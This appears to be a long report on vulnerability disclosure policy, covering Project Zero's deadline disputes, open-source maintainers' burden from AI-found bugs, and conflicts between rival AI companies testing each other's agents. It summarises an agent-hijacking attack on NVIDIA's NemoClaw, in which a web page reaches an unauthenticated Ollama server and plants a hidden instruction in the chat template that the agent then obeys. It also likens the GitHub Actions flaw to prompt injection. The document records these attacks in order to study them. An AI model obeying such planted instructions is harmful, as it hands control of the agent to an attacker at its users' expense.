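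A second Windows flaw caused the bigger argument. It was in the service that sets up a user's folders at login, and again it gave higher privileges to someone already on the machine. SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw* traces the correspondence. Project Zero reported the flaw in October. In November Microsoft said it planned to release a patch in February and asked for more time, and Google replied that the deadline was "fixed for all vendors and bug classes". Microsoft then moved the patch up to 13 January, two days after the deadline. Google refused to wait and published the flaw on 11 January.

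Betz's post, published shortly afterwards, described Google's decision as "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, so that companies can plan for them, and Google knew the date. Two more days of secrecy would have done users little harm unless attackers already had the flaw. But the same correspondence is good evidence for deadlines, because after Google's refusal in November, Microsoft fixed the flaw a month earlier than planned.

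On 15 January Project Zero published a flaw in how Windows encrypts data that programs hold in memory. Microsoft had a stronger case this time. According to the bug report quoted in CIO's *Google goes public with more Windows bugs*, Microsoft had planned the fix for January but had to pull it "due to compatibility issues", and now expected to release it on 10 February. Moussouris had described this problem five years earlier, and Google's deadline made no allowance for it.

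These disclosures are not known to have hurt anyone. When Microsoft (2015) fixed the login flaw, it had no information that anyone had publicly used the flaw to attack customers, although the flaw had been public for only two days. Microsoft also told eWeek that it knew of no attacks using the two flaws published in mid-January, and that an attacker would need another flaw to make use of the memory-encryption one. The 2010 flaw was far more dangerous because the victim only had to visit a web page to be attacked.

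The following week, Project Zero disclosed three flaws in OS X, the Mac operating system, that it had reported to Apple in late October. Threatpost's *Unpatched Apple Vulnerabilities Latest Google Project Zero Disclosures* describes how the deadlines ran out one after another. One flaw seems to have been fixed already. Fixes for the other two were in a test version that Apple had given to developers that same week, according to MacRumors' *Apple's OS X 10.10.2 to Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), and Apple released the update on 27 January. Apple did not argue in public. Engadget's *Google reveals Mac security holes before Apple's fix is ready* (2015) reported that its usual policy was not to comment on such flaws until it had a solution.

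### The grace period

Google introduced the 14-day grace period on 13 February 2015. To get it, a vendor had to tell Google before the deadline which day it would release the fix. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday moved to the next working day, and any flaw published before it was fixed would already have a CVE identifier. Google also applied the 90-day deadline to flaws found by the rest of its security researchers. It called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", between the 45 days allowed by CERT, a long-established coordinator of vulnerability reports, and the 120 allowed by the Zero Day Initiative.

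The new rule would have settled only some of that winter's disputes. The login flaw and the Apple flaws would have qualified easily. The December flaw was borderline because its repair came 14 or 15 days after publication, depending on the time zone. The memory-encryption flaw would not have qualified, since its repair came 26 days after publication. The grace period therefore helped vendors whose repair was ready but whose release date fell slightly too late, but it did little for a vendor whose repair had failed its tests and had to wait for the next monthly release.

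Google presented early figures as a sign that deadlines worked. Of the 154 Project Zero flaws that vendors had fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days. The share was 95% for the 73 flaws reported and fixed since 1 October 2014. The second figure overstates the improvement because it leaves out flaws that were still unfixed on 13 February 2015. Any flaw reported after mid-November and fixed by that date had necessarily met the 90-day deadline.

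### Edge and Windows 10, 2018

The limits of the grace period became clear in February 2018, when Project Zero published a way around a protection in Microsoft's Edge browser. The protection was meant to stop an attacker who had taken over a page's process from creating new code to run there. Microsoft had told the team that the fix was more complex than it first thought and would miss the February release. Microsoft expected to ship the fix on 13 March, after both the deadline and the 14-day grace period.

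Companies that release patches once a month are likely to run into this often. If a fix misses one Patch Tuesday, the next is four or five weeks away, so a 14-day extension reaches it only about half the time. Microsoft could release patches outside the schedule, but it would lose part of the testing time and the predictability that the schedule provides.

Days later, Project Zero disclosed a Windows 10 flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges. MSPoweruser's *Google reveals another "High Severity" unpatched Windows 10 issue* reports that Microsoft had missed both the 90-day deadline and the 14-day extension. Microsoft and Project Zero also assessed the flaw differently. According to OnMSFT's *Google's Project Zero outs another yet to be patched Windows 10 security*, Project Zero had reported it in November together with a related problem. Microsoft fixed the related problem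 and rated this one "important", one step below its top rating, but Project Zero did not allow extra time for the lower rating.

Relations were sometimes more cooperative. Forshaw (2019), a Project Zero researcher, describes working with Microsoft on a class of mistakes in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft published its own account of the investigation and of how to avoid such mistakes in future code.

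### Fortnite's installer

In August 2018 Epic Games released Fortnite for Android phones through its own website, so it did not have to pay Google the usual 30% share of sales in the Play store. Players first downloaded a small installer, which then fetched the game. Google's Android security staff, who are separate from Project Zero, found that another app on the phone could swap the downloaded game for a malicious program just before the installer ran it. They told Epic on 15 August.

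Epic released a fix within about two days. It asked Google to keep the details private for 90 days so that players could update. Google published them on 24 August, after the fixed installer had been available for a week, and said this was its standard practice. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, thanked Google for the audit but called the quick publication irresponsible and accused the company of seeking publicity at Epic's expense.

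Google was following the rule it had announced in 2015, under which details could appear after 90 days "or sooner if the vendor releases a fix". This rule gave vendors less secrecy if they fixed a bug quickly. Epic took two days and got about nine days of secrecy, while a vendor that took 89 days got 89. Epic wanted more time for its users to install the fix, not more time to produce it.

The Epic case is also the clearest conflict of interest in these disputes. Google was reporting a flaw in a product built to bypass its own store, and the flaw seemed to confirm Google's warnings about installing apps from elsewhere. The finding was still correct and serious, and it made Epic's players safer. Any report from one competitor about another can be both valid and in the reporter's interest, which is why the timing gets so much attention.

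### Spectre and Meltdown

Google's longest exception was for Spectre and Meltdown, which were reported in June 2017. They were flaws in the way processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain that can let a program read memory it should not be able to access. Repairs required work from several chip makers, the makers of operating systems and browsers, and the large cloud companies. Project Zero published the details on 3 January 2018, 216 days after the report.

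A flaw that affects most of the world's processors is about the strongest case for letting the companies that must fix it set the disclosure date. Even so, the companies did not keep to the date they had agreed on, 9 January. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and began to work out the reason, so Google and the others published six days early.

Project Zero has since become more wary of such arrangements. It says sharing reports privately among affected companies has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. By default, it refuses third parties' requests for an early look.

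The exception raises doubts about the claim that Project Zero treats every vendor the same. Google was one of the affected companies and used the extra time to protect its own cloud services. The number of companies involved is enough to explain the delay, and a rival in the same position would probably have received it too. Project Zero has also given competitors exceptions. Apple got 145 days in 2016 for a flaw known as "task_t considered harmful", and in 2020 Microsoft got 23 days instead of seven for a Windows flaw that attackers were already using. But Project Zero decides who gets an exception, and in January 2015 it told Microsoft there were none.

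### Full 90 and the GitHub Actions flaw

In January 2020, Project Zero began its Full 90 trial, which addressed the kind of complaint Epic had made. Under the trial's rules, Epic's players would have had about 88 days to install the fix. Project Zero kept the 14-day grace period.

That year's best-known dispute involved GitHub Actions, a service from Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub that runs a developer's scripts automatically when something happens in a project, such as the arrival of a new bug report. Scripts could give the service instructions by printing specially formatted lines, and the service scanned everything a script printed for them. Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero realised that scripts often print text written by strangers. If a script printed the title of a bug report, a stranger could put an instruction in the title to change the script's settings and, in many cases,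 run commands.

This is very close to prompt injection, since the service could not distinguish the developer's instructions from a stranger's text. The instructions had a fixed format, so GitHub could stop accepting the dangerous ones, which makers of AI agents can't do. But blocking them would break the scripts of every customer who used them legitimately.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Wilhelm reports the flaw, with a deadline of 19 October |
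| 1 October | GitHub publishes an advisory, rates the flaw moderate and asks customers to stop using the commands |
| 16 October | GitHub asks for the 14-day grace period, and Project Zero agrees |
| 1 November | GitHub says it will not disable the commands in time and asks for another 48 hours |
| 2 November | Project Zero refuses and publishes, on day 104 |
| 16 November | GitHub disables the commands |

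GitHub wanted the 48 hours to warn customers and set a date for the change. Project Zero replied that its rules allowed no further extension. Microsoft had been two days short in January 2015, and now GitHub, which it owned, was two days short at the end of the grace period that Google had introduced because of the earlier case. Some vendors will narrowly miss any fixed deadline, and moving it only changes which ones.

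The more important lesson for AI tooling is that meeting a deadline can depend on customers' work as well as the vendor's. GitHub could write the change in a day, but its customers had to rewrite their scripts first. The owner of an agent framework or a protocol such as MCP can face the same problem if the only real repair is to remove a feature that other people's software uses. A 90-day deadline puts pressure on the vendor, but most of those customers will never have heard of it. They can at least learn from publication that they have a reason to hurry.

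### Three different complaints

Vendors have objected to the deadline's length, its rigidity and its enforcement by a competitor, often all in one statement.

| Dispute | Report to publication | Repair | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows help program, 2010 | 4 days | 33 days after publication | Length |
| Windows login flaw, 2015 | 90 days | 2 days after | Rigidity, and a competitor's motives |
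| Windows memory encryption, 2015 | 90 days | Planned for 26 days after | Rigidity after a failed repair |
| Edge, 2018 | 90 days | Planned for about four weeks after | Length, for a difficult repair |
| Fortnite installer, 2018 | 9 days | A week before | Time to install, and a competitor's motives |
| GitHub Actions, 2020 | 104 days | 14 days after | Rigidity |

Few of these disputes are about whether 90 days is too short in general. Ormandy allowed four days, which almost nobody would defend as a rule. In the cases from 2015 on, vendors mostly wanted a particular date just past the limit, or time for users to install fixes they had already made. Evidence that vendors tend to finish shortly before whatever deadline they have suggests that a longer one would mostly have postponed these disputes.

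The complaint about competition is harder to answer with figures. Betz wrote that it would be wrong for Microsoft's researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a deadline and then publish before the fix existed. Readers of MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* were blunter, and the highest-rated comment accused Google of sabotaging its rivals while Android phones went unpatched. Google answered that its own products had the same deadline and that Project Zero had reports about Chrome and Android in progress.

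Robert Graham of Errata Security thought both Google and Microsoft were serving themselves. In *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), Graham argued that Microsoft had imposed a disclosure policy that suited it ten years earlier, when it dominated the security industry, and now objected to Google doing the same. Graham also wrote that Google's automated tests let it release a new version within 24 hours, while Microsoft's older process could not keep up. A rule that applied equally to both companies was therefore much easier for Google to follow. Graham still sided with Google, arguing that software will always have flaws and users need fast repairs.

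The same imbalance exists among AI companies, since a hosted agent is much quicker to update than a chip driver. If the company with the hosted agent sets the deadline for both, the chip maker can fairly complain, even when nobody intends harm.

The complaints about rigidity and about competition also conflict. If Google had given Microsoft two more days in January 2015, it would have had to explain to Apple a week later why Apple could not have a few extra days too. Refusing to make exceptions was Google's best defence against accusations of favouritism. OpenAI has chosen the flexibility that Microsoft asked for, so it has to ask each competitor to trust its judgment.

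## The case for reporting no faster than maintainers can repair

When Google and Microsoft argued about disclosure deadlines, both had engineers who could make the repairs. Many open-source projects have one or two volunteers who work in the evenings, and the number of reports troubles them more than the deadline on each. These maintainers argue that AI has made flaws easy to find, while the same few people still have to repair them. A rich company that sends a volunteer dozens of reports, each with a deadline, is therefore imposing unpaid work.

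Bressers (2026) says in *Dear Open Source Developers* that flaws used to be hard to find and fix, but are now easy to find and still hard to fix. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a Linux Foundation project, cites a count of 88,601 publicly catalogued flaws (CVEs) for 2026 up to 29 October, 125.3% more than by the same date in 2025. The count includes flaws in commercial products and flaws that people found without AI.

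Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked detail or identified no real error. Some projects have closed their bug bounties because they received so many of these reports. The problem with correct reports is different, in that somebody has to act on them.

Paying volunteers a little does not necessarily get more done. On an Openwall mailing list, the developer Russ Allbery wrote that people with full-time jobs often have a firm limit on their volunteer hours. Tips and irregular payments do not raise that limit, because the job has to come first. People who reach the limit drop the tasks they like least.

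### FFmpeg and Google

Many programs rely on FFmpeg, a free video library. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in its decoder for LucasArts Smush, an old game-video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers announced a patch on X on 30 October and said they aim to play every video file ever made. They also called the finding "CVE slop".

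In another post, quoted by PiunikaWeb (2025), FFmpeg's developers asked whether "trillion-dollar corporations" should use AI to look for flaws in "people's hobby code" and then leave volunteers to fix them. Google had supplied no patches and had rated most of its findings low or medium severity. According to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, the developers also resented having to treat every automated report as urgently as a critical flaw. Google's security team stood by its deadline. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard also defended publication, arguing that the public benefits from knowing about flaws even if maintainers have more work for a while.

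An attacker chooses which file to send, so a program that accepts any video may run the old game's decoder too. This makes the game's age a weaker argument than FFmpeg's other one, which is that Google finds the flaws and FFmpeg's developers have to repair them. That division of labour long predates AI bug-finding. In January 2014 Google (2014) thanked the developers for the "hard work" of repairing flaws that two of its researchers had found in an effort known as "FFmpeg and a thousand fixes". Big Sleep lets Google find flaws with much less human labour, but it did not give FFmpeg more developers to repair them.

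### The libxml2 maintainer's refusal

A similar dispute arose earlier that year over libxml2, a library for reading XML, a common format for structured data. It did not involve Google's researchers or AI. Apple, Google and Microsoft all use libxml2, but by 2025 Nick Wellnhofer was maintaining it alone and unpaid. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes three reports that an employee of the security firm Positive Technologies filed on 7 May. In one, the employee described a way to crash the program and asked Wellnhofer for a CVE number and an expected patch date, but did not supply a patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not regard them as critical to security.

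The next day he announced that libxml2 would stop honouring embargoes, the periods of secrecy between a private report and publication. Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports* quotes him as saying that security reports took "several hours each week" and that most of the secrecy around security issues was "just theater". He would now treat the reports "like any other bug", making them public at once and fixing them when somebody had time.

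Michael Catanzaro, a contributor to GNOME, which hosts libxml2, feared that attackers would exploit the published flaws. He agreed that wealthy companies should supply maintainers, and said that otherwise flaws would pass their deadlines and become public unrepaired. Wellnhofer replied that those companies should never have put libxml2 in their browsers and operating systems. According to Brockmeier, the project had received about $11,000 in total, including $10,000 from Google that seems to have paid for maintenance in 2022.

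The refusal shows a gap in Project Zero's case for deadlines. Wellnhofer had no customers and had already stopped keeping reported flaws secret, so a deadline could not pressure him. It could pressure the companies that ship libxml2, but only if they learn of the flaw and treat it as their own problem.

Wellnhofer then warned in the project's description, which OSnews reproduces, that libxml2 was "badly tested" and foolish to use on untrusted data. The libxml2 page now credits several volunteers, and the project again accepts confidential reports on a "best effort" basis. The page still advises against using the library on untrusted data.

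In October 2026 the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, adopted part of the same idea by asking for reports of low and medium severity to go straight to its public bug tracker. Bressers supports the change because secrecy uses up maintainers' time. They cannot put a secret repair in the public code repository, run the usual automatic tests on it or ask the community to review it. Bressers admits that the benefits of going public are still speculative, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers. The curl rule avoids most of that danger by covering only the less serious reports.

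### Anthropic's public record

Anthropic's dashboard has the best public figures on how fast maintainers can repair the flaws a company's models find. Anthropic published the first set of totals below in May and the second in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6.1% | 12.4% |
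| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, but the number awaiting repair almost tripled. Over those 164 days, the total reported grew by about 21 a day and the total repaired by about three. The growth in reports is approximate because in November Anthropic found many duplicates among its reported findings and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

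Many of the reports in the November total were recent, so the final share repaired should be higher than 12%, but recent reports cannot explain the whole backlog. Every report in the May total was at least 164 days old by November, and even if all 629 repairs had gone to that group, they would cover only 39% of it. The true share is probably lower, since some repairs must have gone to newer reports. Removing duplicates from the May total would raise the 39% ceiling somewhat.

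Anthropic may also miss repairs that look like ordinary maintenance, and its definition of "patched" excludes repairs made before its report. The total also includes trivial bugs, flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, and unchecked reports that may be false, so a project could have repaired everything dangerous and still have a low score.

The severity ratings could in principle show whether that has happened, but Garrity criticised them in June because Anthropic did not publish the measurements behind them. Security teams usually score a flaw with CVSS, a standard system that records, for example, whether an attacker needs a password or can attack remotely. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell why Claude rated flaws higher than the outside firms did, or whether Claude, the firms and the maintainers used the same scale.

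Garrity also found that the record gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of the 27 repaired findings it then listed, although all 27 had one. It also left out CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only CVE that Anthropic had mentioned when it announced the project. By November Anthropic had added that CVE and a missing identifier for the publishing program Ghost. In the meantime, a company that uses CVEs to check its software could have overlooked the findings.

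In *Release of libxml2 2.9.13* (2022), the maintainer Wellnhofer called the CVE system "severely flawed" for open-source projects because anyone can request a CVE identifier without consulting a project's maintainers.

Anthropic has not reported most of its findings. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its 23,019 candidates at its pace until then. By November it had 37,966 candidates, and the number it had not reported had risen from 21,423 to 32,879, although many of these will turn out to be false or duplicates.

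### Review, pacing and patches

Several companies now accept that a finder should do more than send reports, and the most common promise is human review. Anthropic's policy says each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed, but 63% of the reports in the November total went out without the outside firms' check, partly at maintainers' request.

Review spares maintainers false alarms, but it would not have settled either of the 2025 disputes, because FFmpeg and Wellnhofer complained mainly about real bugs of little importance. Review is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's capacity to check findings by hand as the bottleneck.

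To limit the volume of reports, Anthropic promises not to send a large batch of them to one project without first trying to agree on a rate that its maintainers can sustain. This was evidently needed, since eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The promise does not apply to flaws under active attack. Anthropic does not publish the agreed rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps to them.

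An agreement with one finder also doesn't limit the others. If five companies each limit themselves to ten reports a month, the maintainer can still get fifty. Pacing could work better through a shared channel such as Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June. Akrites has a common response team and a single disclosure process, and its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Shared channels can also leave people outside them exposed for longer. Saini, in *AI Openness*, criticises commercial schemes that develop repairs in secret and give them to paying subscribers or approved members before the public.

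FFmpeg's developers wanted patches, and Anthropic includes a candidate patch where its tools can produce one, but maintainers still have to check it. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a few of the patches Anthropic sent to curl were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the repair. One report had the problem backwards. Applying its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

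OpenAI has tried having the finder do more of the repair. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which security engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them and then help with patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 51 public issues in its early results, 19 of them already closed with a fix. The engineers also wrote code themselves. For python.org, they added an automatic check for insecure scripts and repaired everything it flagged. The 37% repair rate is three times Anthropic's, but the sample is tiny and the public tally omits most private reports. The programme also depends on skilled labour, so it will be hard to extend to thousands of flaws.

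### Scanning on request

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. A project's core maintainers apply by submitting a small configuration file and instructions for building their software. If Anthropic accepts them, its models scan the code at intervals and email a bundle of reports, with steps to reproduce each flaw and, where possible, a patch. No person reviews the reports first. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that unreviewed findings have no deadline, though a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later validates one. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the program.

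Consent removes much of the unfairness, and some well-staffed projects like the results. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. A working exploit made them quick to verify. Testers examined 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a normal report, 11 were genuine duplicates, and one was invalid.

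Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, points out that this sample left out medium and low ratings, where much of the tedious sorting happens, and that the testers work for Anthropic. Two projects' experience suggests what the sample missed. Cornelißen quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, on a batch of 74 reports. Stenberg, who leads curl, counted 45 alleged vulnerabilities in curl's first batch.

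| Project | Reports | Identified a real problem | Confirmed as a vulnerability or given a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | 74 | 72 (97%) | 5 (7%) |
| curl | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

In both projects, the reports nearly always identified a real problem. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because some of the wolfSSL reports without a CVE may still have described vulnerabilities. Stenberg judged the curl reports to be of high quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of the curl findings low and one medium. curl's maintainers lowered the rating of the medium one and accepted four of the others. They classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports they had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold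 for calling something a low-severity flaw.

The reports still took considerable work. Stenberg filed them over several days to spare the team, which then "worked fiercely" to assess them. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November, 13 days after the email arrived. Stenberg wrote that no user had ever run into these problems and that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But Cornelißen quotes Stenberg crediting the scanner with finding one of the worst curl flaws of the last few years.

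Cornelißen's main objection is that the service helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page also describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library with two overworked maintainers has to wait for Anthropic's human reviewers. Cornelißen adds that the terms make the project responsible for checking every report and patch, limit Anthropic's liability to $1,000 and require secrecy until a flaw is fixed. curl put its 45 reports on a public tracker, which seems to conflict with the secrecy requirement unless Anthropic had agreed to the disclosure.

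Having no deadline is fair to volunteers, but a serious finding can then sit unread in a long email with nobody to follow it up. Better instructions to the scanning model might reduce the number of irrelevant findings. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes first giving the model a reviewed threat model, which states the attacks a project is meant to resist. Scans then cost about a fifth less, and maintainers could exclude findings outside the threat model.

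### Money and free models

Anthropic has given maintainers much more in computing credits than in cash. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits for Anthropic's programme of AI-assisted security work. It also lists donations of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to Apache. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic added $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers. According to TNW (2026), these grants will fund patching live flaws, automating that work and designing software that rules out whole classes of attack. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription.

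That makes about $4 million in cash and up to $135 million in credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity. They can pay for draft patches and a first sorting of reports, but they don't free maintainers from their day jobs. If Allbery is right about the ceiling on volunteer time, a steady part-time salary would help many projects more than extra credits would, because those projects are short of people who know the code well enough to approve a change.

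### Attackers and the agreed pace

Attackers have no reason to wait while a maintainer clears a backlog. The software company Metabase makes this point in *Welcome to the Strip Mining Era of OSS Security* and advises maintainers to assume that anyone can now find the flaws reported to them. Stenberg thought other people with capable models would probably have made the scanner's 45 curl findings too. At least one duplicate discovery is documented in OpenSSL, where Garrity notes that the security firm AISLE found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same one.

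Holding a report back does not make the flaw safer. It just keeps the report in the finder's database instead of the maintainer's inbox. If the maintainer is too busy to repair anything more that month, the delay leaves users no worse off during that time. But the maintainer cannot prioritize a report they have not seen, so the finder has to decide whether it should come before the others.

Pacing reports is much easier to defend for minor bugs than for dangerous ones. Anthropic says it gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, which is the right order if the ratings are accurate. An exemption from the agreed pace only for flaws under active attack is too narrow, because a finder usually learns of an attack after it has hurt someone. A finder could instead report every serious flaw immediately and pace the rest. Under that rule, Anthropic could have spread all 45 curl findings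 over several months at very little risk.

### AI frameworks with paid staff

The maintainers' argument rests on unpaid labour, so it is much weaker when a project has paid staff. Anthropic's record lists volunteer libraries alongside ClamAV, Firecracker and Temporal, which have companies behind them, and Anthropic's policy is to consult them all about pace in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of Cursor can hire engineers to repair their coding agents and can use models to help. A sudden surge in reports would strain them too, but Bressers observes that closed-source vendors now release more security fixes in a month than they once did in a year, so funded companies can evidently increase their output when they have to.

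AI tooling also contains plenty of code without such backing. One person may have written an MCP connector in a weekend, and a commercial agent may depend on a library like libxml2. A finder should check who would do the repair. When a rich company's product uses the faulty library, that company can write the patch and offer it to the maintainer, which is roughly what Wellnhofer wanted from Apple and Google.

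An agreed reporting pace has a further drawback between rivals. Two companies that each find flaws in the other's agent would both gain from reporting slowly, and their users would have no way of knowing. A volunteer who asks for fewer reports has run out of spare time, whereas a funded vendor chooses how many security engineers to employ, and its users bear the risk of that choice.

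## The case for neutral testers instead of rivals

Two companies that test each other's agents might go easy on each other, but either could also use the tests to hurt the other. The testing company decides which product to attack, how many engineers to assign, when to publish and how much publicity to seek. Even if every report is accurate, the overall picture can be misleading because the public never hears about the products the company chose not to test. People who want neutral testers object to a competitor making these choices when outsiders can't see how it decides. They can object without accusing any company of bad faith.

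Engineers who spend weeks attacking a rival's coding agent also learn how it works, perhaps in more detail than the rival would like. Their employer can use what they find to protect its own systems first, as OpenAI's policy allows.

Using AI models as testing tools adds another conflict. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the company's generally available models block most security work, so professionals who want fewer blocks have to apply to Anthropic. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that organisations that join must let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, though the company planned to offer an option without retention. Without that option, a company that used Claude to test OpenAI's software would leave a record of its findings with one of OpenAI's main competitors.

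### NVIDIA as supplier, tester and vendor

NVIDIA sells chips to the AI industry, including the companies whose coding agents its red team attacks. This gives it a commercial reason not to embarrass large customers, and gives customers who need its chips a reason not to dispute its reports. A supplier's conflict of interest differs from a rival's because a supplier is more likely to understate problems than to exaggerate them. There is no sign that either incentive has affected a particular report, such as its researchers' report on OpenAI's Codex.

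NVIDIA also releases its own agent software. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, network connections and processes the agent can reach. NVIDIA's red team recommends this kind of isolation to everyone who deploys agents, which is sound advice but also favors NVIDIA's own product.

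In August, outsiders found a serious flaw in NemoClaw. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that a developer could lose control of the model behind their agent just by visiting a hostile web page. NemoClaw can run that model on the developer's own computer through Ollama, an open-source model server that requires no password and instead relies on two checks of where a request comes from. NemoClaw started Ollama in a way that let other machines connect, which disabled one check, and the web page could get around the other.

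The attacker could then edit the template that turns each conversation into text for the model. In the demonstration, the researchers added a hidden instruction to the template, and the agent followed it in later conversations. The sandbox did not prevent this because the change was in the model server, outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA released a patch on 25 August, the day the researchers published. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA rated the flaw "High", at 8.1 out of 10, but listed its possible effects as leaked information and denial of service. The researchers thought the silent change to the model was much worse. NVIDIA also listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so administrators had to look for the specific code change to know whether they were safe.

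A tester can be independent of every AI company and still gain from a frightening result. Itach and Luz work for Oasis Security, which does not make a competing agent but does sell security for "non-human identities", the accounts and permissions that software such as AI agents uses. Luz told SiliconANGLE that the damage an AI system can do depends on what it has permission to use, rather than on how well it is isolated. This is a reasonable reading of the flaw, but it also promotes the kind of product Oasis sells. The report was the team's first since the security company Cyera agreed to buy Oasis for a reported $1 billion.

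### What outsiders can check

Google's Project Zero shares unpublished reports only within the team, which includes a small number of Google security engineers who work there part-time on "20% projects" alongside their main jobs. Project Zero admits that refusing to tell other colleagues can make things "a little awkward at the office". It argues that an exception for Google would gain the company little, because other people find most of the flaws that vendors patch. The team reports flaws in Google products through the same process an outsider would use.

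Project Zero's early announcements let outsiders check, at least roughly, how Google's products are treated, though nobody outside Google can check who has read a report. Three of the first six announcements concerned what appeared to be an internal Google product, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*. Project Zero's list for 2026, updated on 3 November, has 107 entries.

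| Owner of the product | Reports | Fixed | Past the deadline, unfixed | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 44 | 11 | 0 | 33 |
| Google | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Samsung | 14 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Adobe | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 26 | 21 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 107 | 57 | 6 | 44 |

Google had the worst record on the list. Of the 11 reports on its products that had come due, five had passed the deadline without a fix, compared with one of 52 for everyone else. Two flaws in its Pixel phones had gone unfixed for 231 days. Project Zero evidently doesn't hide Google's failures. The figures also weaken the complaint that Google sets deadlines only it can meet, since its own phone business often misses them.

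The list is much less informative about how the team picks its targets. Apple, Google's main rival in phones, accounts for 41% of the entries, and 40 of its 44 entries concern code that processes images. Such code is a natural target because an attacker can reach it by sending somebody a picture. The pattern could come from a campaign against Apple or from one research project that found many related flaws. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what else the team examined and for how long.

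None of the list's 107 entries concerns an AI agent, an agent framework or a model server. Project Zero's safeguards have a long record with phones and operating systems, but the list contains no evidence of how they would work with a competitor's coding agent.

Anthropic's public ledger is harder to check. Garrity found in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by 9 November the ledger included 7,349 findings, about a fifth of the company's total, and marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had counted 629 fixes a week earlier, so an outsider could confirm only about a third of them from the ledger. Because Anthropic withholds a project's name until the disclosure period ends, outsiders can't tell until then whether it is treating two competitors alike.

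### Coordination centres and governments

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of security flaws between finders and vendors since 1988. It does not sell a competing product, and it is especially useful when one flaw affects many companies that must coordinate. A rival could report a flaw to CERT/CC and leave the timing of disclosure to it, subject to its 45-day limit. But CERT/CC mostly handles flaws that others have found, and it cannot order vendors to fix them.

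Neutral organisations can also become bottlenecks. The news digest Last Week in AI reports that researchers asked MITRE on 2 March 2026 for a CVE identifier for a flaw in Ollama and had no answer by 26 April. They then asked Echo, which can also assign CVEs, and received one on 28 April. Ollama had fixed the flaw without labelling the update as a security fix, so without a CVE its users had little reason to install it quickly.

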